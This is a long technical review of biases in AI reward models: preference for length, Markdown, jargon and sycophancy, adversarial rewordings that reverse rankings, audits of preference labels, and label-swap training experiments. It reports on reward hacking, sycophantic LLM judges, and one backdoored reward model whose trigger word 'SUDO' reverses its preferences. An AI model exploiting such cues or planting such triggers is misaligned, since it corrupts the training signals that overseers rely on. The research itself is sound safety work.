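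| Style of the right answer | Against a concise wrong answer | Against a detailed wrong answer | Against a detailed wrong answer with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Detailed with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Easy accuracy is the average of the three cells in which the right answer has the more elaborate style. Normal accuracy covers the cells in which the styles match, and hard accuracy covers those in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. As *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains, a model that judges content should do well on all three measures, while one that uses length or Markdown as a shortcut should do well on easy and poorly on hard. A model that judged only style would score 100% on easy, about 50% on normal and 0% on hard, so its average would be about 50%, the same as random guessing.

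Liu and colleagues give an example in which correctness barely affected a reward model's score. The model gave a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat 4.48 and a version with the wrong physical concept 4.47, a difference of 0.01. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score by 0.19, to 4.66.

The best model in the original 2024 results, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0% on the easy cells, 74.7% on the normal ones and 46.6% on the hard ones. It recognised many errors when the styles matched, but did no better than chance when the wrong answer had the more attractive style. Thirteen of the top 20 models scored below 50% on the hard cells.

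SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct had the opposite pattern, with 57.5%, 67.6% and 69.4%. It was least accurate when the right answer was longer or more formatted, which suggests a bias toward short, plain answers. SOLAR is a chat model used as a reward model through the probabilities it assigns to answers. This method can't fully explain the pattern, because Tulu 2, another chat model used in the same way, had the usual pattern, with 86.9%, 66.7% and 37.7%.

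SOLAR's results also show why the hard score shouldn't be used alone. It had the highest hard accuracy of the top 20 models but ranked fourteenth by average score. A model that always chose the plainer answer would score 100% on the hard cells without assessing the content of either answer.

The same caution applies to methods that correct reward models. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) finds that existing length corrections consistently raise hard accuracy and lower easy accuracy. Some loss of easy accuracy is expected when a model stops using length as a shortcut. Normal accuracy is a better measure of whether the model still detects errors, because style favours neither answer in those comparisons.

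### Newer models on the same splits

Those 2024 scores are now out of date. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained eight small reward models on preference pairs that they had selected and relabelled using human checks and language-model judgements. They trained most of the models on 26 million pairs. The best known, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, still led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard when *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested it.

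To compare models, it helps to separate how well they recognise errors from how much they like style. A rough way is to convert accuracies to log-odds. The log-odds of normal accuracy measure the effect of correctness, and half the difference between the easy and hard log-odds measures the effect of style:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Effect of correctness | Effect of style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
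| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% | 2.9 | 0.8 |

Hard accuracy rose by 40 points between the two Skywork models built on Llama 3.1 8B. The effect of correctness nearly tripled, while the effect of style fell by only about a quarter. By this measure, hard accuracy rose mainly because the newer model is much better at recognising wrong answers. Liu, Zeng and colleagues describe their models' preferences as less biased, which may be true, but being better at mathematics and code would also raise hard accuracy.

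An experimental version was also trained on pairs that the selection process had rejected, with their labels reversed. It reached 97.6%, 96.9% and 93.5% accuracy, which lowers the effect of style to about 0.5.

The old and new figures aren't fully comparable, because the domains seem to have different weights. RM-Bench's original results weight the four domains equally, while the Skywork-V2 figures appear to pool all prompts, so mathematics and safety count for more. In a 2026 test of Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, pooling the prompts gives a hard accuracy of 60.0%, close to the 59.7% its developers published, while weighting the domains equally gives 54.9%. Pooling would put the 2024 Skywork model's hard accuracy at 49% to 53% instead of 46.6%, so the improvement to 86.5% is still very large.

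### Real votes for the shorter answer

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, also wanted a test made of pairs that nobody had rewritten. They started with 140,000 votes from Chatbot Arena and kept those on English, single-turn prompts without code where the user had picked a winner. From these, they selected pairs in which the user had preferred the shorter answer and the longer one was at least 1.3 times as long, with at least as much Markdown. Arena-StyleConflict is a sample of 1,000 such pairs.

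| Reward model | RM-Bench hard, all domains | RM-Bench hard, chat only | Arena-StyleConflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 60.0% | 31.5% | 22.9% |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 48.9% | 32.6% | 36.2% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 44.6% | 16.5% | 20.3% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 58.3% | 19.1% | 50.7% |
| GRM-Llama3.1-8B | 50.9% | 30.5% | 34.1% |
| Average | 52.5% | 26.0% | 32.8% |

The low scores on the real Arena pairs agree fairly well with scores on RM-Bench's constructed pairs when the subject matter is similar. The Arena pairs are ordinary conversations, so RM-Bench's chat prompts are the fairer comparison. Three of the five models score about 4 points higher on the Arena pairs than on the chat prompts, and the Skywork model scores about 9 points lower. InternLM2-7B-Reward is the clear exception, with 19.1% on one and 50.7% on the other, so neither test can replace the other when judging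 a particular model. The real pairs seem much harder when RM-Bench's other prompts are included, and the Skywork model falls from 60.0% on RM-Bench to 22.9% on the Arena pairs. But a third of RM-Bench's prompts test safety, where the five models average 85% even in the hard cells.

Accuracy below 50% also means something different in the two tests. In RM-Bench, the correct answer is labeled regardless of style. In Arena-StyleConflict, whether a pair is included depends on the vote. Suppose 60% of users would prefer the longer answer in each of 100 pairs, and each pair gets one vote. About 40 votes will go to the shorter answer, and only those pairs enter the test. A model that perfectly predicts the majority's preference would get all of them wrong. Real pairs vary more, but votes against the typical preference will be overrepresented for the same reason.

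A simple remedy would be to report accuracy on the matching pairs in which users preferred the longer answer. If a model scored 23% on one set and 95% on the other, noisy votes would be unlikely to explain the whole difference.

Liu, Miao and colleagues adjusted the last layer of each reward model to make it less sensitive to features such as length, formatting and confidence. RM-Mistral-7B's accuracy on the Arena pairs rose from 20.3% to 56.1%, and the average for the five models rose from 32.8% to 50.8%. The shorter answer wins in every one of these pairs, so a model that had simply started to favour short answers would improve too. The RM-Bench results have the same weakness, because they report only scores for the hard comparisons. Scores for the easy and normal comparisons would show whether the adjustment removed a bias or reversed it.

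### Do the slices isolate style?

RM-Bench's constructed pairs are only as good as the rewriting. The average lengths of its answers, in tokens, give some reason for doubt:

| Domain | Right answer: concise / detailed / with Markdown | Wrong answer: concise / detailed / with Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 40 / 351 / 423 | 40 / 406 / 489 |
| Safety | 25 / 172 / 385 | 29 / 183 / 438 |
| Mathematics | 319 / 500 / 720 | 321 / 504 / 720 |
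| Code | 503 / 628 / 664 | 488 / 623 / 658 |

Shortening a chat answer from 351 tokens to 40 must remove most of the detail. If the user asked for an explanation, the summary of the right answer may be correct but not very helpful. Summarizing a wrong answer can also remove the sentence that contained the error. Both answers would then be correct, and the label preferring one of them would be arbitrary. Liu and colleagues describe human checks of the original chat answers but not of the summaries.

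When GPT-4o removed the Markdown, the right answers shrank by 5% in code but by more than half in safety, from 385 tokens to 172. Asterisks and heading marks can't account for that much text in safety, so GPT-4o probably removed content there as well.

The normal cells aren't perfectly matched either. In chat, wrong answers are about 16% longer than right ones in both detailed styles. This slightly favors models that prefer short answers and may partly explain why SOLAR had the highest chat average of the top 20 models.

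"Hard" comparisons test a reward model's bias toward style much more strongly in some domains than in others. When a concise right answer is paired with a wrong answer with Markdown, the wrong one is about 12 times as long in chat but only 1.3 times as long in code. Low hard accuracy in code is therefore more likely to come from difficulty in finding the bug. Liu and colleagues found related evidence in Nemotron-340B-Reward, which scores correctness and verbosity separately. Its correctness scores clearly separated right answers from wrong ones in safety, but overlapped heavily in mathematics and code. When correctness scores differ so little, even a small bias toward style can decide many comparisons.

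#### Surface cues in other benchmarks

Tests that don't deliberately vary style can contain unintended cues to the preferred answer. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) notes that in RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the preferred solution often puts its final result in a box, while the rejected one writes it after the heading "# Answer". A model could learn to favour the box and get these pairs right without checking the mathematics.

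*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) searches for such cues automatically. A language model suggests surface patterns without being told which answers are preferred. Each pattern is a small program that returns true or false, such as a check for whether an answer exceeds a certain length. The system tests whether each pattern is associated with the preference labels in one part of the data, corrects for the number of patterns tried, and repeats the test on another part.

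They applied this search to each part of RewardBench 2. In the Focus subset, nine of the ten strongest patterns involved structure, mainly length and formatting, rather than particular words. Markdown headings were informative in Factuality, and a teacher-like opening phrase was informative in Math. None of the 95 candidate patterns survived for Precise IF, which tests whether answers follow exact instructions.

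Length was also informative in Ties, with an odds ratio of 2.0. A pattern that held for about 59% of preferred answers and 41% of rejected ones would have that odds ratio. A rule that used only this pattern, and guessed when both answers or neither fit it, would be right about 59% of the time. That is too weak to explain accuracies above 90% at telling right answers from wrong ones in Ties, but it could affect comparisons between models that differ by a few points.

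The strongest pattern was in Safety, where apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161. This is expected, because refusing is the right response to a harmful request. But a reward model could still exploit the pattern by giving high scores to any apology, so a safety test also needs harmless requests, like those in RM-Bench.

Ravuru and Srivastava did not test any reward models on these patterns, so their results show only what a model could exploit. This limitation matters because, in their experiments on other tasks, one pattern in a dataset about logical relations between sentences had an odds ratio of 10, yet removing it had no measurable effect on either of the two classifiers they tested.

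### When length is part of quality

In all of these tests, length isn't supposed to decide the comparison. But people often want more detail. Someone planning two weeks in Japan would reasonably prefer a day-by-day plan to three sentences, and a reward model that gave both the same score would be worse.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to rate thorough explanations with evidence above brief, vague ones, and that users sometimes ask for a long answer. Their correction still pushes the correlation between length-based predictions and scores toward zero, which is too low a target if part of the 58% preference for longer answers was deserved.

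*Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) takes a more flexible approach. As Zhao and colleagues describe it, the method adjusts the reward to suit the prompt, so a request for a detailed plan need not get the same correction as a request for a date. This seems right in principle, because the useful amount of detail depends on what the user asked. Tests could use the same idea. If people marked which prompts call for detail before seeing any answers, testers could report accuracy on longer and shorter preferred answers separately for each type of prompt. This would help distinguish a model that favours length only when the prompt calls for detail from one that favours it everywhere.

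The best reply to the objection is to hold correctness fixed, as RM-Bench tries to do. Its score never compares two right answers, so a model can prefer the more detailed one without penalty. The model loses points only when it prefers a wrong answer because the style outweighs the error. For chat this is still debatable, since a reader might get more from a 489-token answer with one false statement than from a correct 40-token summary. Having people compare a sample of those pairs would show how often users prefer the answer that the benchmark marks as better.

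Correctness is less open to dispute in mathematics, since more steps or neater headings don't make a wrong solution right. The concise right solutions still average 319 tokens, enough for a fairly complete derivation. The 2024 Skywork model scored 28.4% on the hard mathematics cells, and three of the five models that Liu, Miao and colleagues tested scored between 25% and 32%. A model that merely failed to detect the errors would score about 50%, so models that score this far below chance must be choosing wrong solutions because of how they are presented.

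## Which surface features models use, and whether the labels taught them

A reward model that is more accurate on pairs where the longer answer won may be responding to the extra detail rather than to length. To test this, researchers change only an answer's length and score both versions.

### Editing one feature at a time

Comparing existing answers can badly mislead, as Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, explain. Suppose the negative film reviews in a test set also contain more typos. A reward model that dislikes typos and ignores sentiment would still give the negative reviews lower scores on average. They therefore define the effect of a feature as the average change in score when only that feature changes:

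$$\text{effect} = E\big[r_\theta(x,y^{1}) - r_\theta(x,y^{0})\big],$$

where $y^1$ and $y^0$ are versions of the same answer with and without the feature. A test set normally contains only one of the two, so a language model has to write the other.

The rewriting model also tends to make changes it wasn't asked for. GPT-4o, for example, nearly always corrects typos. Suppose that making a negative review positive raises its score by 0.5 and correcting its typos raises it by 0.3. Comparing the original with the rewrite would then give an effect of 0.8 instead of 0.5. Reber and colleagues therefore have GPT-4o make the negative review positive, then make the result negative again, and they compare the two rewrites. Neither has typos, so their scores differ by 0.5.

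This works if the rewriter makes the same unintended changes in both directions, and if those changes add the same amount to the score whether or not the feature is present. The first condition is doubtful for length, because a model may add facts when asked to lengthen an answer and drop them when asked to shorten one. The two versions would then differ in content as well as length.

Rewriting twice also can't show whether a change in score is a mistake. The average score ideally stays the same if the edit didn't affect quality, but it should fall if the edit made the answer worse. Someone has to compare the edited versions to find out whether quality changed.

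### Five features, judged by models and people

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) combines double rewriting with human comparisons to study length, structure (such as numbered lists), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user) and vagueness (many broad claims in place of a few specific ones).

Each feature was tested with 100 questions. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. Each sycophancy question included an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy, and the vagueness questions were about language-processing research. GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote the answer to add the feature, then rewrote it again to remove the feature.

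Four reward models scored the pairs. Their developers had trained all four on the same preference dataset, Skywork's v0.2. Three people also compared each pair and could choose a tie. For vagueness, these judges were the paper's authors, who knew what the test was for.

The table shows how often the reward models and people preferred the version with the feature, and how often the models' choice differed from the human majority on the same pair:

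| Feature | Reward models prefer it | People prefer it | Models and people disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | about as often | 12.6% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | at most 44% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | less often | over 50% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | over 50% |
| Sycophancy | under 50% | about 50% | 40.6% |

The limit for length follows from the average disagreement over the five features, 39.4%.

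People share the models' strong preference for structure, so it is not a bias by this test. Length is the clearest case of a surface feature that reward models favor and people don't. People preferred the longer version in 30 of the 89 pairs with a majority winner (34%, with a 95% interval of roughly 24% to 44%), well below the models' 60.1%.

Jargon is different because the four models were close to indifferent to it on average, with a rate of 47.5%. Bharadwaj and colleagues nevertheless describe it as another feature that models rely on too much. The models did not share people's dislike of jargon, and their choices did not help predict which jargon-filled answers people would accept. Models and people disagreed on over 50% of pairs, compared with the roughly 48% expected if their choices were unrelated.

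The human judgements were noisy, especially for length. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement score that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a 2–1 vote as two thirds. The score of 71.9% for length implies that only about 16% of those votes were unanimous, compared with 57% for vagueness. When a model disagrees with people on an individual length pair, that is therefore weak evidence against the model. The overall preference rates are more reliable, since random mistakes would push the human rate toward 50%, which means people may dislike padding more than the measured rate of 33.7% suggests.

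The published prompt for removing structure is identical to the prompt for removing sycophancy. This is probably a copying mistake in the paper, but it needs checking. If the published prompt had been used, both versions would have kept their lists, and people and models probably wouldn't have agreed so strongly on structure.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to pick the better answer in each pair. These models, since replaced by newer ones, preferred the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time. The reward models preferred it slightly less often than people did. A bias in language-model judges may therefore be absent from reward models, even though both do the same job in many training pipelines.

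### Padding a correct answer

Quality is easier to check in mathematics, because a correct answer stays correct when someone adds words to it. *One Bias After Another* uses this in a test on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers picked one correct and one incorrect solution. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then rewrote each correct solution to be two to three times as long, and the longer versions averaged 477 words.

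A reward model that ignored length would prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often in both versions. None of the five reward models did:

| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Padded correct solution | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
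| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| Allen Institute Llama-3.1-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

The researchers calculated 95% intervals by resampling and found a significant gap for every model. On GSM8K's standard test set of 1,319 problems, each accuracy would have an interval of about plus or minus 2 to 3 points, so even the smallest gap, 7.5 points, is too large to be due to chance.

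DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, couldn't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length, but its accuracy was 83.7% when the correct solution was longer. An ordinary test in which correct answers tend to be longer would have made it seem accurate at judging mathematics.

The four newer models have the opposite problem. *One Bias After Another* attributes this to training data that developers curated to remove the preference for long answers. That seems plausible, but the study did not examine the data. The experiment also used a single rewrite, by an 8-billion-parameter model that may have introduced mistakes while tripling the length of a solution. Some of the fall in accuracy could be a correct response to those mistakes.

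An experiment on the models' internal states gives further evidence that length caused much of the fall. The researchers averaged each model's internal state over padded solutions and over concise ones, and took the difference as a "length direction". They then removed that component from the internal state before the model produced a score. Accuracy on padded solutions rose from 56.2% to 75.5% for the Allen Institute model and from 71.0% to 81.4% for Skywork's Qwen3-8B. Accuracy on concise solutions barely changed. If new errors had caused most of the fall, removing this component should not have recovered so much of it. For Skywork's Llama model, though, the recovery was only 2 points and not significant.

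Correlating scores with a surface feature can't replace editing that feature and measuring the change, as results from the same models show. Across the varied answers in RewardBench 2, the Allen Institute model's scores rise with length (rank correlation 0.37), as do those of Skywork's Llama model (0.27). Skywork's Llama model also did better on RM-Bench when the right answer had the more elaborate style. Yet padding a correct solution made both models less likely to prefer it. This is probably because longer answers in a varied test set contain more useful material, while padding adds only words. Differences in subject may also contribute.

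#### Hedging and agreement

*One Bias After Another* uses similar edits to test other features. For hedging, the researchers added a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to an answer. When only the correct answer was hedged, accuracy fell by 22.6 points on average. On the maths questions, Skywork's Llama model scored the hedged correct answer higher than the unhedged wrong one only 26.5% of the time. A slight penalty for hedging a correct answer is reasonable, but it should not outweigh correctness.

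For agreement, they edited the question instead, so that the user suggested a wrong answer. They used only questions that the reward model had answered correctly without the suggestion. The models then switched to the user's wrong answer at these rates, with 95% intervals:

| Reward model | Agreement with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 23.7% ± 0.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 30.8% ± 0.8 |
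| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 43.1% ± 0.8 |
| Allen Institute Llama-3.1-8B | 58.3% ± 0.7 |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 63.3% ± 0.9 |

Any change to the question would cause some switches, because a model that barely preferred the right answer can easily switch to a wrong one. Suggesting a second wrong answer, or adding an irrelevant remark from the user, would show how many. Removing a single internal direction did not fix this bias. It reduced agreement with correct suggestions too, or did other damage.

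### Searching for an edit that reverses the ranking

These experiments apply the same kind of edit to every answer and report an average. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) instead searches for an edit that reverses a reward model's preference between a particular pair of answers.

In the paraphrase test, the researchers calculated which five word positions in each answer most affected the score, and GPT-4o reworded the answers at those positions. They repeated this up to 15 times, stopping as soon as the ranking reversed. In the added-phrase test, they attached a warning, such as "This response may be harmful or misleading", to the better answer and an endorsement to the worse one. They tried up to five combinations.

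The pairs came from Anthropic's human comparisons about harmlessness and from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The researchers edited only the pairs that the model had first ranked correctly:

| Reward model | Test set | Initial accuracy | Reversed by paraphrase | Reversed by added phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Anthropic | 61.9% | 41.0% | 36.0% |
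| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | Anthropic | 63.8% | 37.8% | 33.1% |
| Beaver-7B | Anthropic | 53.0% | 53.2% | 76.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | TruthfulQA | 28.4% | 63.1% | 85.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | TruthfulQA | 28.4% | 64.1% | 71.9% |
| Beaver-7B | TruthfulQA | 14.4% | 60.0% | 99.4% |

The 41% reversal rate is how often a search guided by the model's own weak points succeeded, so an ordinary rewording would not necessarily reverse as many rankings. The rate is a good measure of how easily a policy might find wording that wins undeserved reward. It is a poor measure of how much the model relies on wording in general, which could have been tested with random paraphrases of the same pairs.

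The edits may also have changed the answers' quality. The procedure tells GPT-4o to preserve the meaning, but it doesn't have people compare the new answers. In one published example, a calm reply to someone who drinks to feel better becomes a breezy one that opens with "Wow", which a reader could reasonably like less. An answer that warns against itself is also arguably worse.

The TruthfulQA figures are the hardest to interpret. All three models started far below 50%, so the test excluded most pairs. The researchers treated a generated answer as wrong if its similarity to the reference answer fell below a threshold, which could mislabel correct answers that were worded differently. The models might also prefer the generated answers' style. Checking a sample of the labels by hand would help separate these explanations.

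### What the labels favour

Researchers can show that a model uses a feature by editing the feature, but they have to examine the training labels to find out where the model got it.

The simplest audit counts how often the preferred answer is the longer one. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, did this for three datasets and trained a reward model on each, starting from the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's first Llama model. They also measured the correlation between score and length among eight answers to the same prompt. If scores and lengths follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, the longer of two answers gets the higher score with probability $\tfrac12 + \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$, which gives the last column:

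| Dataset | Source of labels | Labels favouring the longer answer | Correlation of score and length | Implied rate at which the model favours the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human raters | 55.7% | 0.72 | 76% |
| Stack | Votes on Stack Exchange | 59.6% | 0.55 | 69% |
| RLCD | Generated automatically | 63.1% | 0.67 | 73% |

Always picking the longer answer matched the WebGPT raters' choices only slightly more often than chance, yet the reward model trained on those choices strongly favoured long answers. The model agreed with 61.5% of the raters' choices, less than 6 points more than the longer-answer rule did.

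Bharadwaj and colleagues ran a similar count for other features on 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data. An answer won 65.5% of the time when only it had a list, and 54.4% of the time when only it had jargon. The jargon figure is close to even. If 500 pairs differed in jargon, its 95% interval would be about 4.4 points either way, so there may be almost no imbalance for a model to learn from.

#### Audits without a list of suspects

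These counts cover only features that someone thought to count. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) derive the features from the data instead. They convert each answer in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtract one list from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild each difference from about four active features out of 32. A language model reads the pairs in which a feature is strongest and describes that feature in words. A regression then estimates how much the feature changes an answer's chance of winning when length stays the same.

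They applied this to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. Some of the results are:

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| Anthropic's human comparisons | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
| PRISM | Has a neutral, formal tone | +9 points |
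| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |

The sustainability result is an example of a spurious feature. Three quarters of the Community Alignment annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to the environment is an unlikely explanation. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the questions. A reward model trained on these labels could learn to mark down any mention of sustainability, even in answers to people who asked about it.

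Preferences also conflict between datasets. Jokes and informality help an answer on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurt it in PRISM, where people discussed contentious topics such as abortion. A developer who mixes these datasets may find no overall preference for or against informality, even though each dataset has a clear one.

Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences that annotators express from those that a dataset can measure. If both answers in every pair use lists, the labels don't show whether people like lists. So when an audit finds no preference for a feature, people may have been indifferent to it, or the paired answers may not have differed in it.

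The readable features also miss part of what a model can learn. They predicted preferences with an average score of 0.672, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a trained reward model reached 0.766. The regression finds correlations, so it can't prove that lists caused people to vote for an answer. This matters less when asking what a model may have learned, because a reward model can learn a correlation whether or not it reflects people's reasons.

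### Taught, amplified or inherited

A bias that appears in both the labels and the model may have come from the labels. Showing that it did requires changing the labels and retraining the model.

Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on Chatbot Arena votes and tested it on the safety part of RewardBench 2, where its accuracy was only 8.9%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. They then reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and retrained from the same starting model. Safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, with no significant change on the rest of the benchmark. The original labels almost certainly taught the model to prefer answers that comply with harmful requests. However, reversing a label both removes an example of the bias and adds an example against it. Deleting the 1,000 pairs instead would have shown how much the original labels alone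 contributed.

The poisoned reward model in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* responds to a surface feature for a known reason, because 10% of its training examples were deliberately corrupted so that the word "SUDO" in a prompt would reverse its preferences. Adding the word reversed 92.5% of the model's correct rankings on Anthropic's comparisons. A model can evidently learn a meaningless cue from a minority of its labels, though ordinary annotation errors are rarely so consistent.

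Correcting a bias with new labels is weaker evidence about its origin, because labels against a feature would reduce a preference for it wherever that preference came from. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained their reward models further on 500 to 1,000 examples per feature, mostly pairs in which they had added the feature to the rejected answer. The models' preference for vague answers fell by 30 points, and their disagreement with people fell by 22.7 points (95% interval 9.4 to 36.0). For jargon, disagreement fell by 17.0 points (2.9 to 31.1). The changes in disagreement for length, structure and sycophancy could have been due to chance.

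#### When is a bias amplified?

A model can favour a feature far more often than the labels do without amplifying the labels' bias. On WebGPT, therefore, the gap between the model's 76% and the labels' 55.7% does not by itself show amplification.

Suppose the longer answer wins in 56% of labeled pairs and nothing else about the answers helps predict the winner. The best-fitting reward model gives the longer answer a bonus of $\log(0.56/0.44)$, or about 0.24. This bonus matches the strength of the preference in the labels, but it makes the model score the longer answer higher in every pair.

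The size of the score gap is therefore a better test than how often a model prefers the list. In the Skywork data, the 65.5% win rate for lists corresponds to a gap of 0.64. A model whose score rose by about that much when a list was added would have reproduced the preference in the labels, while a rise of 2 would be a clear exaggeration. This assumes that the model's score gaps match real win rates in general, which a developer can check on held-out labels. Bharadwaj and colleagues report how often the models preferred the list but not by how much, so 89.5% is compatible with either result.

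They do report that the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with human choices on the edited pairs and +0.36 with the models' choices, and they describe the features as nearly three times as predictive of the models' preferences. The opposite signs matter more than the ratio, because they show that people tended to dislike features that the models favored. This mismatch is real, but it doesn't establish amplification, which is a claim about the training labels, because the human choices came from new judges on new pairs.

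Singhal and colleagues have better evidence of amplification. They tracked the score gap on each training pair over several rounds of training. Most gaps stayed near zero. In the overwhelming majority of pairs that the model got confidently wrong, it had favoured the longer answer. A bonus of about 0.2 would not produce confident mistakes, so the model must have given length, or something that goes with it, much more weight than the labels justified on average.

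They also removed pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On WebGPT and Stack, the correlation between score and length disappeared, as we would expect if the labels were the source. But accuracy on WebGPT also fell to 52.6%, so that model may have learned very little. On RLCD the correlation barely moved, from 0.67 to 0.62, so the number of longer winners can't be the main cause there. The preferred answers may have contained more information, which the model then associated with length, or the preference for length may have existed before training on the labels.

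#### What a model brings with it

Some of a reward model's preferences come from the language model it was built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each model scored every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Gemma-based models gave higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love", and Llama-based models to words about individual achievement, such as "success". Two models from one developer, trained on the same preference data, differed in the same way, with "Love" as the top answer for the Gemma-based model and "Freedom" for the Llama-based one.

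The underlying language models already showed this difference in the probabilities they gave these words, before any training to follow instructions. Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models with the same data and settings, changing only the base model. The difference appeared again, and it persisted when they varied the source and amount of preference data. Labels can't explain a difference between models trained on identical labels, so this is strong evidence that the reward models inherited it from their base models.

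This evidence concerns values in one-word answers, though, not length or lists. Few preference pairs compare "love" with "freedom", so the labels provide little signal to change the preference the reward model inherits from its base model. Lists and long answers appear in most preference datasets, so the labels have far more chance to override the base model's preferences about them.

Malik and colleagues found that reward models rank text from their own base model, or its close relatives, slightly higher than other reward models do. This held when they separated the models by training data. The Skywork models in *One Bias After Another* share a training procedure, yet padding lowers accuracy by 13.9 points for the Qwen3-8B version and 7.5 for the Llama version. The base model may well explain the difference, but the study did not train the models, so it can't rule out other differences between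 them.

Models trained on the Skywork v0.2 data may have learned to favour length from its labels, even though the labels probably did not favour length overall. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe length's correlation with the training labels as about the same as its correlation with people's choices on the edited pairs, where people usually preferred the shorter version. But an overall correlation can hide opposing effects. For example, the labels might favour longer explanations but shorter safety refusals, and a model could learn the first pattern and apply it too widely.

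The learning process is another possible source of a model's reliance on length. A network may learn to use length early because it is easier to detect than a factual error, then keep using it. To separate these sources, a developer could train two base models on the original labels and again on labels balanced for length, then measure how much the same edit changes each model's score. Suppose padding adds 1.0 to the Llama-based model's score and 0.6 to the Gemma-based model's score with the original labels, but 0.4 and 0 with the balanced ones. Then the labels account for 0.6 of the effect in each model, and the choice of base model accounts for the 0.4 difference between the models. Repeating the training with different random seeds would show how much of either figure is due to chance.

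## Training experiments: what models learn from wrong, weak and tied labels

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested what labels teach a reward model by swapping "chosen" and "rejected" on some of the 160,800 training pairs in Anthropic's public human comparisons and training again. Wu left the 8,552 test pairs unchanged.

### Swapping labels at random

Wu used two language models as starting points: DeBERTa-v3-base, with 86 million parameters, and Google's Gemma-2-2B, with 2 billion. Each condition swapped a random 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels. Wu repeated the training with five random seeds for DeBERTa and three for Gemma. The DeBERTa models changed as follows:

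| Labels swapped | Fall in accuracy | Test pairs ranked differently from the clean model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11.3% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20.4% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 43.7% |

Randomly swapping 10% of the labels barely lowered accuracy because most labels still favored the better answer. Many rankings changed, but their effects on accuracy mostly cancelled out. If 11.3% of rankings changed and accuracy fell by 0.9 points, about 6.1% of pairs went from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Two models trained on clean labels with different seeds would also disagree on some pairs, so the swaps did not cause all of these changes.

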